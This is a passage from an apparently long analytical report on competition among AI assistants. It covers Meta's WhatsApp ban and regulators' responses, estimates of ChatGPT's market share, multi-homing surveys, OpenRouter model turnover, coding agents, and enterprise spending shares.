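Distribution can be expensive for a start-up, and even one willing to pay a large sum may not get a lasting position in another company's product. Perplexity's announced payment to Snap equaled about 40 cents for each of Snapchat's more than 900 million monthly users, most of whom would probably never have tried Perplexity. In February 2026, Snap told investors that the two companies had not yet agreed on a wider rollout.

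### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the WhatsApp API that businesses use to exchange messages with customers. OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and several start-ups had used the API to let people talk to their assistants. The ban took effect on January 15, 2026. An airline, for example, could still use AI to answer questions about its flights, and Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app.

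Meta said that it designed the API for businesses serving their customers and that chatbots put an unexpected load on its systems. It added that AI companies had other ways to reach people, including app stores and their own websites. Competition authorities were concerned that Meta was using a very popular messaging service to favour its own assistant.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating the placement of Meta AI in WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy while its investigation continued. The European Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta that the ban appeared to break competition law and that it intended to impose temporary measures. Brazil's authority, CADE, ordered a suspension in January 2026, which Meta challenged in court.

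These were temporary orders and preliminary findings, so they do not establish that the ban harmed competition. The authorities acted quickly because they feared rivals could lose their chance to grow before a full investigation ended. Italy acted within about two months of Meta's announcement, whereas Slack had waited more than five years for the Commission to settle its complaint about Microsoft Teams.

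In March 2026 Meta said it would let rival assistants back into WhatsApp in Europe for a year if they paid a fee for each message. A fee can exclude a rival almost as effectively as a ban. If the fee were 5 cents and a typical user received 200 replies a month, the assistant's maker would owe Meta $10 a month for someone who may be using the assistant for free. Meta can argue that other businesses also pay to send messages and that running the service costs money. To judge the fee, a regulator would have to compare it with Meta's costs and consider that Meta owes no outside company a fee for offering Meta AI on WhatsApp.

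### Whether platform owners have held AI companies back

The Department of Justice (2025) describes Google's search contracts as part of a cycle in which monopoly profits bought preferential treatment, which shut out competitors. The same could happen in AI if the owners of phones, browsers and messaging apps reserve the best positions for their own assistants or for whoever pays most. Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the case in *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*, pointing out that generative AI disrupted Google's business while the court was still considering remedies.

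The court records give some support to the second view. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini. In March 2025 Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI more than 200 million and Gemini about 140 million. Google and Meta each already had billions of users, but neither company's chatbot was used nearly as much as ChatGPT. Cue also testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were using chatbots instead.

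But the fall in Safari searches is weak evidence that AI had ended Google's dominance of search. Google's total US searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% after it added AI summaries to its results, and in September 2025 Mehta found that no rival had taken market share from it. ChatGPT had also grown mainly through its own website and app, which Google and Meta did not control, so its success is weak evidence of how well products that depend on a rival's platform can do.

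The WhatsApp ban was a greater threat to products built around WhatsApp than to ChatGPT. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in total, and OpenAI could direct people to its own app. Luzia, a Spanish start-up that had built its assistant around WhatsApp, complained to the authorities that the ban threatened its business. A platform owner's rule can therefore seriously damage a small AI company while having little effect on the market leader.

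## Who uses which AI assistant: market shares and surveys

Chatbots existed before ChatGPT, including some built on large language models. ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, dates from 1966. The AI companion Replika came out in 2017, and in 2021 Jasper began selling a tool that wrote marketing copy with OpenAI's GPT-3. In August 2022, nearly four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta put a free general-purpose chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online for the American public. If a free public release counts as market entry, Meta has a better claim than OpenAI to being the market pioneer in AI assistants.

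OpenAI's supporters can reply that few people would have accepted BlenderBot as a substitute for ChatGPT, which was much better at following instructions and writing long answers. On that view, ChatGPT started a new category, as Xerox did with plain-paper copying in Lieberman and Montgomery's account.

ChatGPT was the early leader. It had a million users after five days and 100 million monthly users after two months, according to Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*. They credit OpenAI with having "built the market", but an early leader can do that without being first. Golder and Tellis's results for early leaders are therefore a better guide to ChatGPT's long-term chances than their results for pioneers, which did much worse.

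### What each estimate counts

Recent estimates of ChatGPT's share range from 45% to 95%, mostly because they count different things. *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time*, by TechCrunch reporter Ivan Mehta (2026), reports Sensor Tower's counts of the people who use each assistant's app or website in a month. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates from Apptopia, which tracks apps. Cohen and colleagues used Sensor Tower's data on daily app users.

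Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives Similarweb's October estimates of website visits. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite that combines website visits with app sessions. Loupia's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites* (2026) reports how many people reach other websites through each assistant.

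| Unit | Reported by | Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of the app or website | Ivan Mehta | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| App users | Nolan | January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | – |
| Daily app users | Cohen and colleagues | December 2025 | about 79% | 12.5% | under 0.5% |
| Website visits | Momentic | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Website and app sessions | EconoTimes | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |
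| Visits sent to other websites | Loupia | August 2026 | 95% | under 3% | – |

ChatGPT does better on measures that give more weight to frequent use. Someone who opens ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month counts as one monthly user of each, but adds about thirty sessions to ChatGPT's total and one to Gemini's. In December 2025, 43.5% of ChatGPT's monthly app users opened it on a given day, compared with 17% for Gemini and 19.5% for Claude. The average ChatGPT user therefore opened the app on about 13 days that month, compared with about five for Gemini users and six for Claude users.

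ChatGPT also leads in time spent. Huang reports that its average user spends about 215 minutes a month on it, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these times by Sensor Tower's user counts gives ChatGPT 71% of the time people spend on the three assistants, although it has 55% of their combined users.

The second and third rows of the table are harder to reconcile because both count app users, only a month apart, but ChatGPT has 45% in one and 79% in the other. Different countries, samples or definitions of use could explain the gap, so a trend within one series is more reliable than a comparison between two.

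The visits an AI assistant sends to other websites are a poor measure of its popularity because they depend on how it displays links. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* cites data from the measurement firm Statcounter that put ChatGPT's share of these visits at 76.85% in April 2026. In May, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's footnote-style citations with clickable brand names. According to Similarweb, the share of ChatGPT's referrals that went to a company's homepage then rose from under 30% to more than 60%, and total referrals also rose. The new citation style may explain much of the rise in ChatGPT's share of visits from 77% in April to 95% in August.

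Most of these estimates also leave out assistants that people use inside other products. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Similarweb's count for Gemini covers its own website but not Gemini in Google Search or Google's office software. The count for Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, excludes its use inside the social network X. Similarweb warns that its share of traffic is "not a market-share figure". The omission matters here because a company's existing distribution should help it most inside these other products.

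### When ChatGPT fell below half

Sensor Tower estimated ChatGPT's share at 65.3% in December 2024 and 52.8% a year later, according to Digital Applied (2026). The share fell below 50% in March 2026, according to Sensor Tower's own press release (2026), which is the best source for the date. EMARKETER also gives March, but Digital Applied calls May the first reading below 50%. Ivan Mehta wrote that ChatGPT had more than half the market "until January", which doesn't rule out March.

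ChatGPT's share fell below half in March by Sensor Tower's measure, but by Apptopia's it was already below half in January, down from 69.1% a year earlier. In Similarweb's published estimates of website visits, ChatGPT's share stayed above half, falling from 75.7% in February 2025 to about 53% in May 2026.

ChatGPT then regained some of its lost share. It had about 57.4% of website visits in September and 56.6% in October, while Gemini fell from 27% or 28% in May to 24.7%. These comparisons may not cover the same websites, but Momentic also describes ChatGPT's share as rising for several months before October. Graphite found that ChatGPT's sessions also rose, reaching a record 61 billion in September after staying roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026.

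The companies' own user counts also rose. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than a billion in August, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). Ehsan's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was citing 1.2 billion by September 29. Google reported 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app in July and more than a billion in August.

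Google counts users by the month and OpenAI by the week, which may make Gemini look as if it has almost caught up. A person who opens an assistant once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one in four weekly counts. Google's July count was also far above Sensor Tower's May estimate of 662 million users, and two months of growth probably can't explain the whole difference.

### How a leader can gain users and lose share

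Cohen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's share of daily app users fell from 89% to about 79% while its users rose from 122 million to 392 million. These figures imply that its rivals together grew from about 15 million users to about 105 million. ChatGPT gained three times as many users as all of them combined, but its share fell because it captured only three quarters of the market's growth, less than its original 89% share.

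ChatGPT's website visits stayed about level in the year to May 2026 while the market grew, so its share of visits fell. Since its number of users was rising, visits and sessions per user probably fell. People may have moved some of their questions to a second assistant, or many new users may open ChatGPT only occasionally.

Sensor Tower's shares also depend on how many assistants each person uses, because its total of about 2.4 billion users probably counts some people more than once. Digital Applied says that Sensor Tower removes duplicates across channels, so a person who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop should count once. But someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini apparently still counts twice.

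If the total of 2.4 billion users counts people once for each assistant they use, ChatGPT may still reach most people who use an assistant. Apptopia found that one in five AI users had more than one app. If those people used exactly two assistants and everyone else used one, the 2.4 billion would represent about 2 billion people. ChatGPT's 1.1 billion users would then be about 56% of them, compared with its reported share of 46.4% that month.

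The same numbers limit how common multi-homing can be. ChatGPT alone has 1.1 billion users, so the total must include at least that many people. The average person in Sensor Tower's data can use at most about 2.2 assistants a month.

### What users report

Unlike traffic data, surveys can show which assistants people use and why. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven assistants in late 2025. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months and 52.9% had used at least three, with an average of 2.83.

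Awan and colleagues recruited people mainly through Reddit groups about AI and productivity, and through professional networks. More than a quarter of those who described their work were software developers, and about 80% used AI chat daily or almost daily. They used an average of 2.83 assistants, more than the 2.2 that Sensor Tower's figures allow for users worldwide. Some of the difference arises because the survey covers six months rather than one, but these respondents are clearly keener on AI than most people.

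Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey represents the general public better because Pew recruits its respondents at random. It found that ChatGPT was the most widely used chatbot among American adults in every age group. Its results also imply that some people who aren't enthusiasts use more than one chatbot.

Only 8.6% of ChatGPT's users in the survey by Awan and colleagues had switched to it from another main assistant, the lowest rate of the seven assistants. The rate was 31.1% for Claude and 42.1% for Mistral's assistant. ChatGPT's low rate is weak evidence that it is unattractive to people who use its rivals, because it was the first AI chat tool for 100 of its 139 users in the survey. If all 12 switchers came from the other 39, their rate was 31%. A similar adjustment raises Claude's rate to about 44%, so ChatGPT's rate is still lower, but the gap shrinks from 22.5 percentage points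 to about 13.

Among respondents who changed their main assistant, more left ChatGPT than switched to it. Forty had moved from ChatGPT to Claude, Gemini, Grok or Mistral, although someone who moved twice could be counted twice. The largest assistant will supply many of its rivals' users, and a product that attracts most first-time users can keep growing even while it loses more users to rivals than it gains from them.

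People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 among those who started with another assistant. Awan and colleagues suggest that first impressions anchor people's judgement. Schmalensee's theory, that buyers stay with the first product that works, predicts something similar. But many people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it will have stopped using it before the survey, which would also raise the first group's average.

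Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible because people use several assistants. This doesn't follow, since using a second assistant is easier than abandoning the first. Someone may try Gemini every week and still depend on ChatGPT because it holds two years of their conversations. To measure switching costs, researchers would have to observe what happens when people give up their main assistant.

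### Why the shares moved

People who follow the market usually say ChatGPT lost share because Google put Gemini in its own products, rivals released better models, OpenAI put advertising in ChatGPT, and its agreement with the Pentagon made people angry.

Google's placement of Gemini on Android plausibly explains much of Gemini's growth. Gemini's share of website visits rose from 5.7% in February 2025 to 24.4% a year later. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* attributes the rise partly to Android, including notifications that directed search queries to Gemini. In December 2025, 87.4% of Gemini's app users were on Android, compared with 62.5% of Claude's.

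Some evidence fits this explanation poorly. The number of Americans using the Gemini app rose 31% in the year to May 2026, while ChatGPT's rose 87%, according to The Next Web. Gemini should have gained more if preinstallation on phones were the main cause. Its share of website visits also fell after May, although Google was still promoting it in Search, Gmail and Android.

Model releases better explain the timing of some gains. Google launched its image generator Nano Banana in August 2025, and downloads of Gemini rose by 373%. The three Gemini launches that Cohen and colleagues tracked coincided with gains of nearly three percentage points in total. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said Gemini 3, a more capable model, also helped growth.

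Cohen and colleagues compared the 30 days before and after 15 launches by six companies and found that the total number of daily users grew every time, by 13.7% on average, so launches did not simply move people from one assistant to another. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, for example, ChatGPT's audience grew too. The market was already expanding, some launches were less than a month apart, and each brought press coverage, so these increases don't measure the effect of a better model.

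Researchers could separate the effects of placement and quality by comparing Gemini's growth on Android and iPhones. A new model reaches users of both at once, while a new Android button or notification reaches only Android users. Placement would be a good explanation for growth that came mainly on Android after a new button appeared, but a poor one for equal growth on both after a model release.

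Advertising probably did little to start the decline in ChatGPT's share. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026, but the share had been falling steadily since September 2025, according to EMARKETER. By May, 17% of ChatGPT's daily users saw ads. The proportion of American ChatGPT conversations with an ad rose from 14% in May to 26% in June, just as ChatGPT's share of website visits was starting to recover.

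The Next Web reports that 65% of users keep chatting after an ad appears. This doesn't show whether ads drive people away, because some conversations would have ended at that point anyway. OpenAI could find out by withholding ads from a random group of free users and comparing how many people in each group were still active months later.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, after Anthropic had declined a partnership, led some users to leave ChatGPT, at least for a while. In the week of March 9 to 15, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times its average rate, and many appeared to switch to Claude. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. ChatGPT regained its lead on March 6, and by June uninstalls had fallen back towards normal, according to TechRadar.

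The agreement can't explain the fall in ChatGPT's share during 2025, but it may have helped push it below half in March. Its effect on Claude was proportionally much larger. For example, if 5 million people had switched from ChatGPT to Claude, ChatGPT would have lost less than 1% of its users, while Claude would have grown by 10% if it had started with 50 million.

### Claude's growth without a platform

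Claude's growth is the hardest to explain by distribution. Anthropic has no platform of its own, but Rijo reports Similarweb estimates that visits to Claude's website rose from 148 million in August 2025 to 950 million a year later, and that monthly users of its apps rose from 9.1 million to 157 million. In October 2026, Claude had 14.8% of American visits to chatbot websites, close to Gemini's 16.5%.

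Only 0.46% of Claude's website traffic came from paid sources, such as clicks on ads, while 73.6% came directly, for example from people who typed its address. These figures don't justify Rijo's conclusion that Anthropic bought almost none of this audience, because someone who sees a television ad and later types the address counts as a direct visitor. Sensor Tower estimates that Anthropic's US advertising spending in early 2026 was nearly 13 times what it had been a year earlier.

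Monthly visits to Claude rose from 203 million in January 2026 to 824 million in April, a period that includes the weeks of publicity about the Pentagon. They then stayed between 947 million and 969 million from May to August, before Momentic recorded a 24% rise in October. The publicity probably helped Claude, but many of the new visitors stayed after it ended. Returning visitors made up 74% of Claude's audience in August, up from 62% a year earlier.

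Six-month retention also improved, from 25% of new website users to 45%. But by August, only people who had joined by about February could have completed six months, so this figure is little evidence of whether those who joined in March because of the Pentagon agreement stayed. Similarweb could test this by reporting retention separately for each month's new users.

Claude's rise shows that an assistant can reach a large audience through the open web and app stores, without a platform of its own. Owning a platform may still matter. According to Similarweb, ChatGPT lost 23 percentage points of share in the year to May 2026, of which only about 7 went to Claude and most of the rest went to Gemini. Claude might also have grown faster with Google's reach.

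### Meta AI's reach and use

Wide distribution does not seem to have made Meta AI one of the most heavily used assistants. Meta put it in Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and said in May 2025 that it had a billion monthly users across its apps. Google estimated in March 2025 that Meta AI received a little over 200 million queries a day, which would be only about six per user per month. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion queries a day from about 500 million weekly users, or more than 70 per user per month.

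Sensor Tower puts Meta AI's market share below 5% in 2026. This probably understates Meta AI's audience, because Sensor Tower appears to count use of its app and website but not its use inside Meta's other products, such as in Instagram chats.

The number of monthly American users of Meta AI's app rose by 435% in the year to May 2026, the largest percentage increase of any assistant in The Next Web's list. People have to download the app separately, so its growth is weak evidence about the assistant built into Instagram or WhatsApp, although Similarweb treats it as a sign of how well an assistant can spread inside products people already use. Meta's ability to promote the app to billions of people may have helped, but the app was also new and started from a small audience.

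Meta AI thus supports only part of the distribution argument. Meta's reach led a very large number of people to try its assistant, but there is little evidence that they use it often. Gemini had the same weakness in 2025, when its average user opened the app on only five days a month. Google has since reported that Gemini's daily users tripled in a year, faster than its monthly users grew. If that continues, Google will have turned its reach into regular use, which Meta has not yet shown it can do.

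### DeepSeek's surge in 2025

DeepSeek also grew without a platform, but could not keep its share. Days after the Chinese company released its R1 model in January 2025, its free app topped Apple's US download chart. In February, DeepSeek had 8.5% of visits to AI websites, more than Gemini, according to Aigazine's *ChatGPT Holds 61.7% of GenAI Traffic as Gemini Nears 25% Share*.

A year later, DeepSeek's share was 3.2%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*. Similarweb (2026) found that DeepSeek's traffic still grew by 18% between January and December 2025, while Gemini's grew by 548%. But most of January came before the surge, so DeepSeek's December traffic may have been well below its peak. Its US app users fell by 23% in the year to May 2026.

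DeepSeek remained important on phones worldwide. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sensor Tower. Website traffic and American app data can therefore exaggerate DeepSeek's decline.

Weak distribution is one possible reason DeepSeek lost share, but Claude had the same disadvantage and grew. DeepSeek's early advantage, a free model that worked through problems step by step, was also easy to copy. OpenAI began offering free ChatGPT users a reasoning model on January 31, 2025. DeepSeek also faced government restrictions. Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices the following week.

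## What developers and firms buy: usage and spending data

Companies that build software on AI models usually buy access through an API, where a supplier can't rely on defaults or preinstalled apps. Buyers see a price per token (a piece of text, often part of a word), can test several models on their own work, and can often switch models by editing one line of code. If early entry or distribution still protects a supplier in this market, the reason must be stronger than users leaving a default setting unchanged.

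Much of the public data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from nearly every AI company through a single API. Its customers can switch models more easily than most, so its data is better for studying the effect of quality than for measuring loyalty.

### Turnover among the leading models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines usage data from OpenRouter with records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Fradkin has a post at Amazon and two of his other co-authors work at Microsoft, and both companies sell access to AI models. Mert Demirer also worked on the study of GitHub developers and app downloads.

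On OpenRouter, a model typically held first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of tokens, and none had existed in February. The leading company changed too. Anthropic reached 50% of tokens early in the year, Google passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took share from both after it released Grok Code Fast 1 in August. OpenAI had opened its API years before these rivals but did not lead in 2025. But its low share on OpenRouter is weak evidence about its whole business, because many customers buy from OpenAI directly or through Azure.

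Price mattered less than one might expect. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, cost roughly 13% as much as closed models with the same score on an index of benchmark tests (a difference of about 2 in the natural log of price). They write in their introduction that open models consistently had less than 30% of tokens, but in their weekly data the share was about 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December.

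If the models were interchangeable, a 90% discount should have won nearly the whole market. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand. Lisk (2026) found a similar divide in a New York University student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*. When a product's price changed, demand shifted about 15 times as strongly between two open products or two closed ones as between an open product and a closed one. The exact ratio is uncertain, partly because individual models' prices hardly changed and Lisk had to group the models into broader products.

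The Azure records show how much individual firms used each model from July 2023 to June 2025. The proportion of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. But most of these firms sent more than 90% of their tokens to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Azure offered few models from OpenAI's main rivals at the time, so a firm that used one model on Azure and bought Claude from Amazon would appear to use only one. The 2026 version of the paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data and repeats the findings on turnover and price, but not the finding on firms' use of multiple models.

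### The first model that fits a task

Some users stay with a model long after better ones appear. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examines 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage. The researchers work for OpenRouter and a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. They grouped users by the month they first tried a model, then counted how many still used it in later months.

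Most groups of users who started using a model at the same time shrank quickly. But about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it five months later, a much higher rate than among people who started later. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, only the group that joined at its launch in July 2024 stayed in large numbers. No group did so with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

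Aubakirova and colleagues describe a Cinderella "glass slipper" effect, in which customers stay with the first model that meets their needs. Suppose a company wants software that reads handwritten insurance claims correctly at least 98% of the time. It tries each new model, and the first three fail. The fourth reaches 98.5%, so the company builds its software around it. When a fifth model reaches 99%, the improvement isn't worth the cost of testing everything again.

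If this explanation is right, the first-mover advantage goes to the first company to solve a particular problem, and that company may have entered the market late. A company could therefore lose its overall lead but keep the customers whose problems it solved first, while rivals compete for problems no model can solve yet.

The retention figures don't establish this, because they record which model people used but not what they used it for. People who try a model in its first month may have larger projects or be more committed to AI. Those who arrive later also have newer models to choose from. Even in the best groups, about 60% had stopped using the model by the fifth month, though a single request that month was enough to count as retained. But a customer who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to its successor counted as lost, although Anthropic kept the business.

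A better test would follow people who started using a model in the same month and compare those whose task had just become possible with those who already had a working alternative. If the glass-slipper explanation is right, the first group should keep using the model longer.

### How quickly a model loses its share of revenue

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how fast models lose commercial value. A trained model doesn't wear out, so any loss must come from changes around it. They collected weekly data on 358 model versions from 41 developers, sold on OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026, and matched the data with prices and benchmark scores.

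After its first few weeks of growth, a leading model typically lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and about 96% within a year. But OpenRouter was growing so fast that the leading models still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than before, despite losing about nine tenths of their share. Zhang and colleagues think the market as a whole grew more slowly than OpenRouter, in which case their revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

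The loss was much faster for some uses than for others.

| Use | Time for a leading model to lose half its share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks |
| Science | 15 weeks |
| Finance | 19 weeks |
| Legal work | 22 weeks |
| Role-play | 29 weeks |
| Health | 38 weeks |
| Translation | No measurable decline in the first year |

Zhang and colleagues explain these differences with a simple formula:

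**annual rate of decline = *θ* × (1 − *s*) × *g***

Here *θ* is how strongly buyers respond to a model's capability, *s* is the model's market share, and *g* is the yearly growth in capability of the models in use. For programming, *θ* is about 3.0 and *g* about 1.04. A model with a small share should therefore decline at a rate of about 3.1 a year, which halves its share in 11 or 12 weeks, fairly close to the nine weeks observed. The formula also worked on average for models released after the period used to estimate *θ*, though it wrongly predicted a decline in translation.

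Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The company's own newer models took 10% to 14%, or about a third if customers prefer to stay with the same supplier. This pattern seems to conflict with a case study by Demirer and colleagues. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini hardly changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes that result as evidence that new models rarely take users from rivals.

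Both findings can be right. The case study covers the 20 days before and after one popular release, while Zhang and colleagues followed many models for a year. Customers may move first to the next model from the same company, then gradually to rivals.

Even on OpenRouter, switching models takes time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers take about five and a half weeks to complete half of their response to a change in the available models, because they have to test a new model and adapt their software to it.

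These rates apply to buyers who can leave easily. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as application developers who want the option to switch. They note that OpenRouter's data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and AI companies' own products, such as ChatGPT. They expect large companies to change models more slowly. In consumer products, they expect older models to lose users at least as fast as on OpenRouter, because the AI company usually replaces the default model itself.

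A company's advantage also lasts longer than any one model's. When a release put a developer ahead of its main rivals, its lead in capability shrank by roughly 40% to 50% a year, but the revenue it had gained did not measurably decline within a year. An AI company can therefore keep its customers even as its models quickly become obsolete, provided it keeps releasing competitive ones.

### What a customer gives up by switching

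Changing supplier involves more than editing one line of code. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, lists several other switching costs in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The paper compares the effects of R1's release with those of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

People who switch chat assistants lose their conversation history and the personalisation based on it. Programmers have to set up a new agent, decide what it may do, and connect it to the systems that test and release their code. Companies have to rebuild the links between the model and their data, including passwords and access rules. They may also have written prompts and tests to suit one model's behaviour. Most of these obstacles to switching come from using AI as an agent, so they should grow as agents take on more work.

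Many switching costs are fixed, which makes switching more attractive to large customers. Suppose an open model would cut a company's AI bill by 90%. A company that spends $100,000 a month would recover a $60,000 switching cost in about three weeks. A company that spends $1,000 a month would need about 11 months to recover a $10,000 cost, and by then both models would probably be out of date.

Some customers have switched models for large savings. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. On OpenRouter, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 64% of tokens in January 2025 and 62% a year later, but only 23% in July 2026. Cheaper models evidently grew despite the divide that Lisk found in data ending in February 2026.

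The four companies lost less money than these percentages suggest, because usage of their models almost tripled between January and July 2026 and they charge more per token. Taboga cites average 2025 prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still applied and all the other traffic went to open models, the four companies would have collected about 70% of the revenue with 23% of the tokens.

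Customers also can't switch to a better or cheaper model if its developer lacks the computing capacity to serve them. Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers for this reason within days of releasing Kimi K3.

Taboga also argues that investors saw the value of complementary assets. Around the release, shares in the Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which have their own models but also large existing businesses, fell by about 1%. This is weak evidence about distribution, since AI models make up a smaller part of Alibaba's and Tencent's value, and other news also moved share prices that week.

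### GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code

Coding assistants offer a more direct test of distribution, because Microsoft entered early with an excellent channel and later lost the lead. Kite began work on AI code completion in 2014, and Tabnine released a similar tool in 2018. Microsoft's GitHub previewed Copilot in 2021 and began selling it in June 2022, the year Kite announced its closure. Microsoft could offer Copilot to developers who stored their code on GitHub and to users of Visual Studio Code, its popular code editor, and Copilot became the early leader.

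The start-up Anysphere released Cursor in 2023 as a modified copy of Visual Studio Code, most of whose code Microsoft publishes for anyone to use. Developers who switched from Visual Studio Code could keep their settings and work in a familiar program, so Microsoft had unintentionally made its own product easier to leave. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025. It ran in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands, so people could use it without giving up their editor. OpenAI released its Codex agent that spring.

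*Which AI Coding Tools Developers Use at Work* summarises a January 2026 survey of more than 10,000 professional developers (JetBrains, 2026). Between May and July, JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 developers and found that Claude Code had overtaken Copilot (JetBrains, 2026). Bogdanov gives the details in *AI Coding Agents*.

| Tool | Developers using it at work, January 2026 | May to July 2026 |
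|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | about 20% |
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| Cursor | 18% | – |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |

The later Copilot figure is an estimate based on JetBrains' statement that developers used Claude Code twice as often. The two surveys also differed in design, so the size of each change is approximate. JetBrains sells code editors and AI assistants that compete with all four products, but it has no obvious reason to favour Claude Code over Copilot.

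Revenue grew even faster than use. Claude Code's annualised revenue, its current pace extended over a year, rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion in June, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu. In February it was only slightly ahead of Cursor, which had passed $2 billion, according to the blog baeseokjae, which also reports that Copilot had about 20 million users, 4.7 million of them paying.

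By August, Codex was catching up. OpenAI reported 20 million weekly users, and a tracking company estimated that Codex had grown by 20.8% in four weeks, compared with 5.2% for Claude Code. OpenAI had combined Codex with ChatGPT, which gave it access to ChatGPT's huge audience. But OpenAI had been reporting Codex users together with users of ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, so many of the 20 million may not be programmers.

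The latest public code shows no sign that Codex has overtaken Claude Code. Amplifying (2026) counts GitHub pull requests that carry an AI agent's label. In the week to November 23, 2026, Claude Code had about 1.9 million, up 19% in four weeks. Codex had 286,000 and Cursor 107,000, both down 10%. These counts miss private code and unlabelled work, and changes in labelling can distort them. Copilot's count fell by 99% in four weeks to 170, probably because the method stopped detecting it.

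A worse model does not fully explain Copilot's decline, because GitHub began offering Anthropic's Claude models inside Copilot in October 2024. The software around the model may explain more. Taboga notes that much of a coding agent's quality comes from this software, which controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how it recovers from mistakes. Copilot began as a tool that suggested the next few lines of code, while Anthropic designed Claude Code to carry out whole tasks. Docutel's cash machines and Digital Equipment's minicomputers lost their markets after similar changes in what customers wanted.

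Pricing may also have helped. AI companies sell coding agents by subscription, and a heavy user can get far more work from a subscription than from the same money spent on the API. A company that relies on other developers' models, as Anysphere did when Claude Code came out, has to pay them for much of that work, so it may struggle to match the offer. Taboga notes that xAI has since gained data on how developers use Cursor through an acquisition.

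### Where companies spend their money

The most widely quoted data on business spending comes from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm and major investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Menlo led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and took part in the next. Menlo discloses its investment with an asterisk beside Anthropic's name. Menlo's yearly estimates appear in Briefly's *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance, Anthropic is quietly winning* and in a passage quoted by Willison (2024).

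| Share of the enterprise market for language models | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 40% |

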